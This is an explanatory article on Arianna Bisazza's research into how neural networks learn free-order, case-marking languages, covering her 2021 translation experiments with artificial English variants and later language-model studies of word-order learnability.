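# Arianna Bisazza's research on free word order, case marking and what neural networks learn easily

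## Word order, case marking and the use of artificial languages

Arianna Bisazza is a computational linguist at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. She studies why computers handle some languages better than others, and part of her research concerns how languages show who did what to whom. English and Mandarin Chinese speakers do this mainly through word order, while speakers of Russian, Turkish, Hungarian or Tamil use endings or particles on the nouns, which leaves them free to move the words around. Engineers developed most language technology around English and a few similar languages, so Bisazza set out to test whether neural networks are worse at learning languages with variable word order.

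### Subjects, objects and how to tell them apart

*The dog bites the cat* and *the cat bites the dog* contain the same words, and only the order shows which animal does the biting. A Russian speaker can say *sobaka kusaet koshku* or *koshku kusaet sobaka*, and in both sentences the dog bites the cat, because the ending *-u* marks the cat as the object. Linguists call such endings case marking. English is a fixed-order language, while Russian is a free-order language whose speakers still choose an order to signal topic or emphasis. *Koshku kusaet sobaka*, for example, would suit an answer to "What is biting the cat?" Linguists describe a language's basic order with the letters S, V and O, for subject, verb and object, so English is SVO and Turkish is SOV.

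Case endings do not always show which noun is the subject. In the Russian sentence *mat' lyubit doch'* ("the mother loves the daughter"), both nouns have the same form as subject and as object, so a listener has to rely on word order or context. This use of one form for two or more cases is called syncretism. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019) cites a survey of almost 200 languages in which 62% had little or no case marking, 20% had case marking with syncretism and 18% had case marking without it. Roughly half of the surveyed languages with substantial case marking therefore had syncretism.

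Languages with free word order tend to have case marking, while those with fixed order tend to have little or none. This order/marking trade-off is a statistical tendency with exceptions. It arises because many sentences would be ambiguous in a language with neither fixed order nor case marking. Readers of such a language could sometimes rely on meaning, as in *the apples ate the man*, where the man must be the eater. But they couldn't tell who saw whom in *the lawyer saw the doctor*, because either reading is plausible.

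### Learners and their biases

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency, independent of the training data, to learn some patterns more readily than others. Two networks with different inductive biases can fit the same training sentences equally well and still treat a new sentence differently. A language's learnability is how well a given learner masters it, and from how much data. A language that one network learns easily may be hard for another network or for a child.

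BiLSTMs and Transformers, two neural network designs, handle word position differently. A BiLSTM reads the sentence one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards. Each step builds on the state from the previous one, so order is part of how the network computes. A Transformer takes in all the words at once, so its designers have to add a position label, a set of numbers, to each word to give the network information about order. One might therefore expect the BiLSTM to depend more on a stable order.

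### Why experimenters alter languages

When researchers train the same network on Russian and on English, they can't attribute a difference in scores to word order alone, because the languages differ in dozens of other ways and the available texts differ in size and subject. Ravfogel and colleagues point to the confusing results of such comparisons. One comparison found networks worse at subject–verb agreement (choosing *bites* or *bite* to match the subject) in English than in Russian, Italian or Hebrew. Another study reported much worse results for Basque than others had reported for English. Neither finding can be attributed to a particular property of grammar.

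*On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel, 2021) describes two earlier studies of translation difficulty. A 2008 study of pre-neural systems found that the amount of reordering and the complexity of the target language's word forms strongly predicted translation quality. A 2020 study of neural systems found no link between difficulty and several such properties. Both used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are a rare source of the same text in many languages but cover a narrow range of grammars.

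Artificial languages avoid this problem by changing one property and keeping everything else the same. The smallest are toy languages, which an experimenter generates from a handful of words and rules. A toy language can be so small that the network sees nearly every possible sentence in training, and so uniform that meaning gives no hint about which noun is the subject, but it resembles no language anyone speaks. A synthetic variant is closer to a real language. The experimenter takes real text, works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and moves the parts by rule, so that *the man eats the apples* becomes *the man the apples eats*. Vocabulary, subject matter and amount of data stay the same, but so do the hints from meaning, which can hide a network's failure to learn the grammar. Free order in these variants is also usually random, whereas real speakers have reasons for the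 order they choose.

The 2021 paper gives an example from a toy language in which the verb always comes first. The table shows *the little cat follows the friendly dog* beside its reverse, with the invented suffixes #S and #O marking subject and object.

| Language | The cat follows the dog | The dog follows the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed VSO | follows the little cat the friendly dog | follows the friendly dog the little cat |
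| Fixed VOS | follows the friendly dog the little cat | follows the little cat the friendly dog |
| Free order with case | follows the friendly dog#O the little cat#S, *or* follows the little cat#S the friendly dog#O | follows the friendly dog#S the little cat#O, *or* follows the little cat#O the friendly dog#S |

The same string of words has opposite meanings in VSO and VOS. This causes no confusion in a language that uses only one of these orders. In a language that mixes them, position doesn't show which noun is the subject and which is the object, so only the suffixes do. Bisazza and colleagues mixed these two orders for this reason. If they had mixed VSO with SVO, the subject would still have always come before the object, and a network could have ignored the suffixes.

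### Findings before 2021

Comparisons across languages in the early 1980s showed that children learn grammar as readily from word endings as from word order. Psycholinguists who worked mostly on English had long thought word order was the natural way for children to discover grammar. In 2002 Gary Lupyan and Morten Christiansen looked for the same pattern in simple recurrent networks, an early design that processes a sentence word by word and carries its previous state forward. They trained the networks to identify grammatical roles in small languages modelled on English, Italian, Turkish and Serbo-Croatian.

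Christiansen and Dale, in *The Role of Learning and Development in Language Evolution*, recount how networks handled reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly be the subject. The networks did best on Turkish at first. English and Italian soon caught up, and Serbo-Croatian did so later. Children learning these languages had shown a similar sequence. The proposed explanation is regularity. Turkish word order varies but its endings are dependable, English has few endings but a dependable order, and Serbo-Croatian is somewhat irregular in both. On this account, free word order does not handicap a learner if the case marking is consistent. However, the networks and their languages were tiny, and the result did not show what would happen with real vocabulary.

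Research on parsing pointed the other way. A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, an adjective to its noun for instance. In 2016 Gulordava and Merlo, in *Multi-lingual Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, took fourteen collections of parsed text in twelve languages and reordered the words of every sentence while leaving the links between them intact. They measured freedom of order by entropy. For a given type of link, if a share $p_L$ of the dependent words stand to the left and a share $p_R$ to the right, the entropy is

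$$H = -p_L \log p_L - p_R \log p_R$$

which is zero when the order never varies and highest when both orders are equally common. Averaged over all types of link, weighted by frequency, English came out at 0.09, German at 0.21 and Cicero's Latin at 0.42.

They then forced every dependent word onto the same side, which brought the entropy to zero. Average accuracy rose from 85% to 91% with one widely used parser and from 84% to 92% with another. For Cicero, it rose from 67–68% to 87–89%. The Latin words kept their case endings throughout, so the endings evidently had not fully made up for the varied order.

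The reordering also brought linked words slightly closer together on average, and shorter links are easier to parse. To test the effect of link length, Gulordava and Merlo tried another rearrangement, which made the links as short as possible but the order more variable. Scores for Cicero then rose by 12 points with the first parser instead of 21, and scores for German fell by two. Variable order seems to have been the larger problem, at least for these parsers, neither of which was a neural network.

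Ravfogel and colleagues brought the method to neural networks, and Bisazza later adapted their software. They started from about 35,000 sentences of newspaper English whose structure experts had annotated by hand. They used a program to move whole subject and object phrases, producing a version of the text in each of the six possible fixed orders and a free-order version in which each sentence was randomly assigned one of the six. They then removed a verb and trained a BiLSTM to predict whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular, plural or absent. To do this reliably, the network has to locate the subject and the object.

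They also added suffixes to the nouns in some versions. The unambiguous set had a separate suffix for each combination of role and number. A partly syncretic set, modelled on Basque, used one suffix for both singular subjects and plural objects. A fully syncretic set marked only number. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Version of English | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 95.7 | 90.0 |
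| Fixed SVO | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Fixed SOV | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| Fixed VOS | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| Free order, no case | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| Free order, fully syncretic suffixes | 96.0 | 86.1 |
| Free order, partly syncretic suffixes | 99.3 | 93.6 |
| Free order, unambiguous suffixes | 99.2 | 98.7 |

Among the fixed orders, SOV and VOS gave the worst results for subjects. In both, the object comes between the subject and the verb, and the network tended to take the noun nearer the verb for the subject. To test whether this was an inductive bias, Ravfogel and colleagues trained new networks only on sentences without an object. In an SOV language, such sentences fit two rules equally well: the subject is the first main noun of the clause, or it is the last one before the verb. Tested on sentences with an object, the SOV network scored 93% when subject and object had the same number, so confusing them did no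 harm, and 60% when they differed. The network had learned to choose the nearest noun even though the training data did not favour that rule, so the preference came from the network itself.

Without case marking, the network did badly on free word order, but Ravfogel and colleagues say this reveals little about its biases, since any learner would struggle with ambiguous sentences. With unambiguous suffixes, it did better on free order than on any version of English without case suffixes. It scored about as well on fixed VOS with the same suffixes (98.9% for subjects, 99.5% for objects), so free and fixed order differed very little once both had case marking. Bisazza and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agreement prediction is harder in free-order languages, but the results support this only for the version without case marking. The suffixes were also especially helpful in this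 task because they showed number, which the network had to predict, and marked the relevant nouns. Even suffixes that gave no information about role raised subject accuracy by more than seven points.

Earlier results were mixed. Free word order did make parsing harder, but it hardly affected agreement once the endings were clear, and it caused no lasting difficulty for the small networks of 2002. According to Bisazza and colleagues, nobody had yet directly studied how free word order affects translation quality. They would find that the answer depended on the amount of training data.

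### Bisazza's aims

Bisazza worked on machine translation well before 2021. Her Leiden University profile, from an earlier post, lists a doctorate from the University of Trento in 2013, work at Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the University of Amsterdam, and a focus on "challenging language pairs". Her early papers deal with difficult word forms and word orders. In 2009 she and Marcello Federico split Turkish words into smaller units before translating them into English, which halved the share of words missing from the system's vocabulary. A year later they worked on moving Arabic verbs, which often come first in the sentence, into their English position. In 2018, she, Ke Tran and Christof Monz found that networks that process words in sequence captured the nested structure of sentences better than networks that do not. This was a reason to keep testing BiLSTMs after the Transformer had overtaken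 them in translation.

Her stated motive is equality between languages. The 2021 paper opens by saying that in language technology "language equality is far from being reached", and it rejects as unfounded the belief that neural translation would work equally well for any pair of languages given similar amounts of data. If some grammars are harder for current networks, collecting more text will not by itself close the gap, and most languages have little text to collect. In 2025 Bisazza was still writing of the need to "overcome the English-centric bias in NLP [natural language processing] research". InCLow, the group she leads at Groningen, aims for technology that works for many languages and studies what the attempt can teach about human language. Her work with Yuchen Lian and Tessa Verhoef on simulating speakers comes out of that second interest.

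Children learn Turkish or Russian from far less language than a network needs, which makes them an obvious model for training one. The University of Groningen's *Training language computers like children learn a language* (2024) describes Bisazza's project based on this idea, for which the Dutch Research Council awarded €800,000 in 2023. In an advertisement for a doctoral post on the project, Bisazza wrote that current systems are "still far from displaying the learning abilities of humans in many languages". She planned to use artificial languages to test whether known features of adults' speech to children help a network learn word endings. In May 2025 she reported an early result from her group, that training language models on speech addressed to children was "unfortunately *not* beneficial for syntax learning", at least under the usual training methods.

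## The 2021 translation experiments

Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel wanted to know whether neural translation systems do better with fixed-order languages, and how far case marking can make up for the lack of a fixed order. They started with toy languages, which let them control all of the networks' input, and then moved on to altered English.

### Toy languages

The toy grammar contained six nouns, six verbs and six adjectives. Every sentence had a verb, a singular subject and a singular object, and either noun could have an adjective. A program generated 10,000 sentences and their translations into a second toy language, which was modelled on Dutch and always used SVO order. Bisazza and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing.

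The source language came in the three versions shown earlier: VSO, VOS, and a random mix of the two with the suffixes #S and #O. The networks were a two-layer BiLSTM, a small two-layer Transformer and a large Transformer with the usual six layers. A translation counted as correct only if the whole sentence was right.

After 1,000 training steps, every network translated both fixed-order languages perfectly. The BiLSTM and the small Transformer also translated the mixed-order language perfectly by then, but the large Transformer did not. Bisazza and colleagues think it probably had too many adjustable parameters for such a simple task, which is consistent with the small Transformer's success.

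The mixed-order language always took slightly more training steps to learn. This may be partly because the suffixes enlarge the vocabulary, turning six noun forms into twelve. When Bisazza and colleagues separated the suffixes from the nouns, so that the network read *dog* and *#O* as two words, the delay shrank but did not disappear. They took the remaining delay as a hint that real free-order languages might need more training data. The toy experiment could not test this, because extra training steps only repeat the same sentences. A test required a realistic vocabulary and training sets of different sizes.

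### Altering English

Bisazza and colleagues took English sentences and their French translations from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Ravfogel and colleagues had used newspaper text with hand-annotated structure, but that text had no translations, so Bisazza's team annotated the Europarl English with a parser. They then used an adapted version of the earlier software to move the subjects and objects, producing fixed-order variants in SVO, SOV, VSO and VOS. They left out the object-first orders because few languages have them. In the free-order variant, the software chose one of the six possible orders at random for each sentence. In another version, it shuffled all the words to show how well a network could do with no information from word order.

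Some variants also had case suffixes. The table shows part of an SOV example from the paper, where *nsubj* stands for subject, *dobj* for direct object, *arg* for either one, and *sg* and *pl* for singular and plural.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Her sisters often invited her |
| SOV, no case | Her sisters her often invited |
| SOV, unambiguous case | Her sisters.nsubj.pl she.dobj.sg often invited.dobj.sg.nsubj.pl |
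| SOV, syncretic case | Her sisters.arg.pl she.arg.sg often invited.arg.pl |

As in the earlier agreement study, the unambiguous suffixes show role and number, while the syncretic ones show only number. The verb repeats the unambiguous suffixes of both nouns. In the syncretic example it repeats only the number of its subject, which can identify the subject when one noun is singular and the other plural. The subject of *invited.arg.pl*, for example, must be the sisters. If both nouns are singular, the suffixes do not show which is the subject. All the variants drop normal English verb agreement (*say* instead of *says*) to keep the comparison with the case-marking versions fair.

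The French translations were the same for every English variant, so any difference in scores had to come from the English side. Translation scores are not comparable across target languages, partly because a system has more ways to get a word wrong in a language with many word forms. Bisazza and colleagues chose French because it has a fixed order and fairly simple word forms, yet differs enough from English that a system cannot simply translate word by word.

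### Scoring the translations

BLEU, the most widely used automatic score, measures how much of a system's output also appears in a human translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), defined it as

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of single words in the output that match the human translation, $p_2$ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. The first factor lowers the score when the output's length $c$ is less than the human translation's length $r$. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

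Because BLEU checks only short sequences, a translation can swap whole phrases and still score well. Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, give the example of a Japanese sentence meaning "he was interested in world history because he read the book". A system that swaps cause and effect, producing "he read the book because he was interested in world history", gets a BLEU score of 74. They proposed comparing the order of the words instead, and this is the basis of the score called RIBES. In simplified form,

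$$\text{RIBES} = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the right order}}{\text{all pairs of words}} \times P^{\alpha}$$

where the pairs include only words that match the human translation, $P$ is the share of output words that match, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much unmatched words count. The swapped sentence has 21 of its 55 pairs in the right order, so it scores 38. On Japanese–English patents, scores of this kind ranked translation systems much as human judges did, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.52 for BLEU. They had no such clear advantage for translation between European languages.

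Even RIBES cannot show whether a network has learned the grammar if the meaning of a sentence makes clear which noun is the subject. Bisazza and colleagues therefore wrote a challenge set of 7,200 short sentences in which either noun could be the subject. The set includes both *The president thanks the minister* and *The minister thanks the president*. The sentences combine ten nouns, such as *teacher*, *child* and *candidate*, in the singular and plural with ten verbs, such as *respect*, *invite* and *attack*. Half are negative. The software reordered these sentences and added suffixes to match each variant, and the network trained on that variant translated them.

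A system that translated every word correctly but guessed which noun was the subject would average a little over 70 on the challenge set, so a score of 74 does not mean that 74% of the translations are correct. If a system swaps the president and the minister in French but gets everything else right, 7 of the 15 word pairs are still in the right order, counting the full stop as a word, and the sentence scores 47. Negative sentences with the same error score slightly lower.

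### Results with 1.9 million sentence pairs

The largest training set had 1.9 million sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU for 5,000 ordinary Europarl sentences held out from training, and RIBES for the challenge set.

| English variant | Transformer, Europarl BLEU | Transformer, challenge RIBES | BiLSTM, Europarl BLEU | BiLSTM, challenge RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3 | 97.7 | 39.4 | 98.0 |
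| Fixed orders (average) | 37.8 | 97.6 | 37.9 | 97.9 |
| Random order, no case | 37.5 | 74.1 | 37.1 | 75.1 |
| Random order, syncretic case | 37.3 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 75.4 |
| Random order, unambiguous case | 37.3 | 98.1 | 37.3 | 97.7 |
| All words shuffled | 25.8 | 83.2 | 18.5 | 79.4 |

On ordinary sentences, random order made almost no difference to the Transformer. It lost 0.3 BLEU points compared with the fixed orders, and its RIBES score was 84.2 instead of 84.5. On the challenge set, its score fell from 97.6 to 74.1, about what guessing would give, which is the best anyone could do here.

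This problem is hard to see in Europarl sentences because they contain so many other clues to which noun is the subject. Meaning is one clue, since a parliament can adopt a report but not the reverse. English pronouns also keep their case forms in the variants without suffixes, so *she* and *her* still differ. Many verbs also have no object that a network could confuse with the subject. In the newspaper text that Ravfogel and colleagues used, only 35% of verbs had an object.

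With unambiguous suffixes, the Transformer scored 98.1 on the challenge set, as well as with any fixed word order. With syncretic suffixes, it scored 84.4. In half of the challenge sentences, one noun is singular and the other is plural, so the number on the verb can identify the subject. A network that always used this clue and guessed in the other half would score about 86, so the Transformer seems to have learned most of what it could from the syncretic suffixes. The syncretic suffixes barely helped the BiLSTM, which scored 75.4 with them and 75.1 without.

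Networks trained on shuffled words scored 83.2 and 79.4 on the challenge set, which is puzzling because guessing should score lower when neither order nor endings show the roles. Bisazza and colleagues do not discuss this. It is a reason to trust the large contrasts, such as 74.1 against 98.1, more than the exact scores in between.

Apart from syncretic case, the two designs differed less than expected. The BiLSTM did slightly better with SVO, the order closest to French, and lost much more when all the words were shuffled. But it scored only 0.8 BLEU points lower with random order of subject, verb and object than with the fixed orders.

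An earlier experiment had suggested a larger gap. Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, rearranged about 131,000 German sentences of exactly 18 words, always moving the word in a given position to the same new position, and trained networks to translate the result into English. The BiLSTM's BLEU score fell from 22.3 to 19.7. A Transformer that learned its own position labels scored 24.8 before the rearrangement and 24.9 after it. This makes sense because a learned label has no built-in relation to the labels of neighbouring positions, so the network can learn the new positions as easily as the old ones. With the more common kind of label, which a formula computes from sine waves, the Transformer's score fell from 25.1 to 23.9.

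Bisazza and colleagues used the sine-wave labels, so their Transformer differed from the design that had proved insensitive to word order. They suggest that the 2019 experiment overstated the BiLSTM's difficulties because it split phrases in a way that no language does, whereas their own variants kept subject and object phrases whole. The 2019 experiment also rearranged every sentence in the same way, so it tested whether a network can learn an unfamiliar fixed order rather than a free one.

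### Results with less data

Few language pairs have 1.9 million translated sentences, so Bisazza and colleagues repeated the experiment with random samples of 100,000 and 10,000 pairs, using only the Transformer and one fixed order, SOV. They also added a variant with both fixed order and case marking, which makes it possible to separate their effects. The table gives RIBES scores on the challenge set, with unambiguous suffixes in the case-marking variants.

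| English variant | 1.9 million pairs | 100,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 97.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| SOV with case | 97.7 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Random order | 74.1 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Random order with case | 98.1 | 84.5 | 57.4 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of case marking when the order stays fixed. With 1.9 million pairs, case marking does not reduce the score, but it lowers the score by 3.3 points with 100,000 pairs and by 4.6 with 10,000. The suffixes add no information beyond what the order already provides, but they create more word forms, so the network sees each form less often. In the full data, the suffixes increased the vocabulary by 180%.

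The second and fourth rows both have case marking and differ only in word order, so comparing them shows the effect of free order. Free order again made no difference with 1.9 million pairs, but it lowered the score by 2.0 points with 100,000 pairs and by 7.5 with 10,000. At the smallest size, it lowered the score more than the suffixes did. The gap between SOV without case and random order with case was 5.3 points at 100,000 pairs and 12.1 at 10,000.

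Case marking raised the score for random order by 11.6 points with 100,000 pairs but lowered it by 5.7 with 10,000. With so little data, the network apparently could not learn what the suffixes meant but still had to handle the extra word forms. Missing vocabulary probably lowered the scores further, since the rarest word in the challenge set occurs about 80 times in Europarl and a sample of 10,000 pairs would on average contain it less than once. The 10,000-pair scores therefore reflect a general failure to translate as well as confusion between subjects and objects.

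On ordinary Europarl sentences, grammar affected scores much less than the amount of training data did. SOV without case scored 37.9 BLEU with 1.9 million sentence pairs, 25.3 with 100,000 and 8.8 with 10,000. Random order with case scored 37.3, 24.1 and 7.8. Bisazza and colleagues conclude that free-order languages with case marking need more data to reach the same quality. The challenge set clearly supports this, though on ordinary sentences the disadvantage was about one BLEU point. They averaged only a few runs for each score and report no spread between runs for the smaller training sets, so a two-point gap, such as the drop with free order at 100,000 pairs, is less certain than the larger ones.

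The results above come from suffixes with separate parts for role and number, as in Turkish. Russian endings usually combine the two, and different groups of nouns take different endings for the same case. To imitate this, Bisazza and colleagues first replaced each suffix with a single syllable, such as *-kar* for a singular subject and *-ker* for a plural object. They then randomly divided the nouns into three classes, each with its own set of endings. With 1.9 million or 100,000 pairs, the type of suffix made little difference on the challenge set. With 10,000 pairs, the score fell from 57.4 with separable suffixes to 54.8 with single syllables and 53.1 with three classes. Scores on ordinary text showed no consistent pattern.

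Bisazza and colleagues also tested translation into Czech and Dutch, with 100,000 pairs each. Czech has rich case marking and very flexible word order, while Dutch has no case marking on nouns and its word order depends on the type of clause. SOV English again had the best RIBES scores for both languages and case-marked free-order English the worst, though the differences in BLEU were even smaller than for French.

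### Limits of the design

Russian listeners can often tell from the preceding sentences why a speaker has put the object first, but the random variant offered no such clues. It also used all six orders equally, whereas real free-order languages tend to have one order that is much more common than the others. A network would probably find a language with one dominant order easier to learn from a small sample. But a good translator from Russian also has to convey the emphasis that word order expresses, which the experiment did not test because its orders were chosen at random.

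Parser errors affected every variant. The SVO version should have been almost identical to the original English apart from the missing verb agreement, yet the Transformer lost 0.6 BLEU points on it and the BiLSTM lost 1.1. Bisazza and colleagues attribute the losses to awkward reordering after parser errors and argue that comparisons between variants remain valid because all of them were affected. The case-marking variants may have been affected a little more, since a parser error there can give a noun the wrong suffix as well as move it to the wrong place.

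The case systems were small, with suffixes for three roles and two numbers. Russian has six cases and also marks case on adjectives, which creates more word forms but also gives a listener more clues. Bisazza and colleagues suspect that their suffixes were too few to affect overall translation quality much, and they left richer systems for later work. They altered only the source language, so they also left open how well networks translate *into* languages with free word order.

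The challenge sentences are short, with one clause, a present-tense verb and common words. This may explain why the BiLSTM handled SOV and VOS well, although the BiLSTM in the earlier agreement study often took the wrong noun for the subject in those orders. Longer sentences can be much harder. Choshen and Abend checked translations of German expressions whose parts are separated in the sentence, such as a verb and its particle. The share translated correctly fell from 60% when the parts were one word apart to 38% when they were five words apart.

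Each network in the 2021 paper learned from scratch on a single pair of languages. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* that such networks poorly represent current practice, in which large models learn from many languages together before they translate any of them.

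## Later tests on language models and real languages

Most later tests of word order used language models, which predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. This means they also have to predict which order a variant of English will use, which the translation networks of 2021 never had to do because they read existing sentences. The language models' scores therefore have to be interpreted differently.

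### Predicting word order

Researchers usually score a language model by its surprisal, the negative log-probability that it gives to the word that actually comes next. Averaged over a text of $N$ words, this is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

and lower is better. Perplexity, another common score, is $2^S$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

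Suppose a language uses all six orders of subject, verb and object equally often and at random, as the free-order English of 2021 did. Even a perfect model cannot predict the order of the next clause. This uncertainty adds $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, of surprisal per clause: $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, for the first position, which has three equally likely options, and one bit for the second, which has two. A model that has learned both languages perfectly will therefore still have higher surprisal on this language than on a fixed-order one, so the difference is not evidence of an inductive bias.

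The choice of word order adds less uncertainty in real free-order languages than in artificial ones. In the Turkish text used for *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a set of language-understanding tests, the orders OSV, OVS, VSO and VOS together made up 3.07% of clauses with both a subject and an object. Even if SOV and SVO shared the rest equally, the choice of order would add only about 1.2 bits to such a clause, and context would make some of that choice predictable. Nearly three quarters of the clauses with a finite verb had no stated subject.

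Experimenters can avoid the extra bits by shuffling according to a fixed rule. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (2026), Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues drew one rearrangement for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length in a language. Anyone who has the list of rearrangements can restore the original text, so shuffling adds only the information in that list. For sentences of up to 80 words, the list takes less than 4 kilobytes for a whole corpus. If surprisal still rises, the cause is the network's difficulty with the new order.

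A model that works from left to right has no information at the start about how long the sentence will be, so it cannot yet determine which rule applies. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that this complication in the method may explain part of the difficulty.

### Toy languages

White and Cotterell (2021) tested language models on 64 toy languages in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, published the same year as Bisazza's translation paper. They wrote one small grammar with six switches, each reversing the order of one construction, such as verb and object or adjective and noun. Apart from word order, every language contained the same sentences, made of invented words with particles marking subjects and objects. They trained a Transformer and an LSTM on ten samples of 10,000 sentences per language. An LSTM reads words in sequence like the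 BiLSTM, but only forwards.

The LSTM reached nearly the same perplexity on all 64 languages. The Transformer's perplexity varied considerably, but not in line with how common each word order is among human languages. It did about as well on OVS, which very few languages use, as on SOV, the most common order in the world. The LSTM's result conflicts with the earlier agreement study by Ravfogel and colleagues, whose network did better on SVO than on the other fixed orders. White and Cotterell point out that the earlier study kept English word order inside phrases, which may have favoured SVO, the English clause order.

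El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, trained models on short sentences from 96 toy languages and tested them on longer ones. Word orders that are common in human languages tended to be easier for the models, but this link was weaker when the test sentences were as short as the training sentences.

Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, compared toy languages directly with real ones. They combined all six orders of S, V and O with five two-way choices to make 192 fixed-order languages (6 × 2⁵). The vocabulary had 50,000 invented words. For each language, they trained a small GPT-2-style Transformer on ten independent samples, at sizes of 5 and 10 MB.

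These models did best on left-branching languages, in which modifiers and other dependents come before the word they belong to, as in Japanese. The position of relative clauses mattered most. Putting *that drinks milk* before *cat* rather than after lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points at 5 MB, although real languages that put the clause after the noun outnumber the others by about four to one. Among the basic orders, SOV was the easiest on average at 5 MB, but at 10 MB the three orders with the verb before the subject were the easiest and SVO was the hardest.

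For real languages, Arzt and colleagues used Goldfish, a collection of models each trained on a single language. The Goldfish models have the same basic design as the toy-language models, but those with more training text are larger. Their developers adjusted the amount of text for each language so that all the languages had about the same amount of content. The table gives median scores for 65 of the 68 languages, leaving out three VSO languages. Scores are in bits per character of the English translation, which allows comparison across languages, and lower is better.

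| Basic order | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO (32 languages) | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| SOV (22 languages) | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| No dominant order (11 languages) | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

With 5 MB of text, word order made no difference. With 1,000 MB, SOV languages required about 10% more bits than SVO languages. SVO was the easiest order in real text, although it had been the hardest in the larger toy corpora.

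Arzt and colleagues conclude that the preference for SVO comes from the training data, since the same type of network showed the opposite preference on toy languages. Results from multilingual models partly support this. The XGLM and mGPT model families did better on SVO languages, but BLOOM did not. Of BLOOM's 28 SVO languages, 21 are Niger-Congo, and most of those had very little training text.

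It remains unclear which property of the data causes the SOV disadvantage. The disadvantage still grew with the amount of text after Arzt and colleagues allowed for the complexity of word forms, the share of text taken from web crawls and how well resourced each language is. Only the level of resources had a visible effect, explaining about a fifth of the growth. They suspect differences in text quality, which they could not measure directly. Meaning may also matter. In the toy languages, where any noun can go with any verb, subjects were the easiest part of the clause to predict and verbs the hardest. In real languages, verbs were the easiest and subjects the hardest. A toy language without meaning is therefore a poor guide to which word order will be easy for a network in real text.

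Languages without a dominant order, in the bottom row of the table, did about as well as SVO languages at every size, including the small sizes at which the 2021 translation networks had done worse on free order. (The middle sample of 2021, 100,000 Europarl sentences, is roughly 15 MB.) But the "no dominant order" label is imprecise. The database that supplied it gives Belarusian this label and lists Russian as SVO, although the two are about equally flexible. The score also averages over every word of ordinary text, where the disadvantage of free order was small in 2021.

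### Shuffled and rearranged text

Mayer Martins and colleagues worked with real vocabulary and real endings. They took 650,000 training sentences of Europarl in each of ten languages. Five usually count as fixed-order (English, French, Portuguese, Swedish and Danish) and five as free-order (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Finnish and Estonian). To control the degree of shuffling, they drew each rearrangement $\pi$ with probability

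$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Turning *the robot paints the cat* into *robot the paints cat the* takes two swaps. A high value of $\theta$ leaves most sentences nearly intact, zero makes every rearrangement equally likely, and a strongly negative value reverses the sentence.

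Surprisal rose in all ten languages as the order became more irregular and was highest around $\theta = 0$. Reversing sentences had little effect. The average difference in surprisal between mildly shuffled normal order and mildly shuffled reversed order was only about 6% of the rise caused by fully irregular order. The networks evidently depended much more on words having regular neighbours than on the direction of the sentence.

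As a group, free-order languages such as Czech and Finnish were no more robust to shuffling than fixed-order languages such as English (p = 0.55), even though their endings still show each noun's role. But with five languages in each group, the test could have detected only a large difference.

Vocabulary statistics, such as the share of a text made up by its 100 most frequent words, average sentence length, average word length and the number of distinct word forms, predicted the differences between languages better. Using these statistics, Mayer Martins and colleagues predicted each language's surprisal from the other nine and explained 97% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.97$). That figure combines all levels of shuffling, so it includes the rise in surprisal that the languages share. Within a single level, the statistics explained 79% on average. They also partly reflect grammar, because a language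 with many case endings has many rare word forms. Mayer Martins and colleagues name complex word forms as a main factor in resistance to heavy shuffling, which fits the idea that endings partly make up for irregular order.

This extends the 2021 account from invented suffixes on English to the endings of real languages, and from one degree of word-order freedom to a range of degrees, but it does not test that account's central claim. The shuffling broke up phrases more than any free-order language does, and the corpus size did not vary. Average surprisal also does not show whether a model can distinguish the subject from the object.

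Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each of about 300 sentences per language and had two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, fill the gap. When all the other words were scrambled, accuracy fell almost to zero in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and even Russian, despite its word endings. However, the models had learned from normal sentences and saw shuffled ones only at test time, and a random string of words is not acceptable in Russian either.

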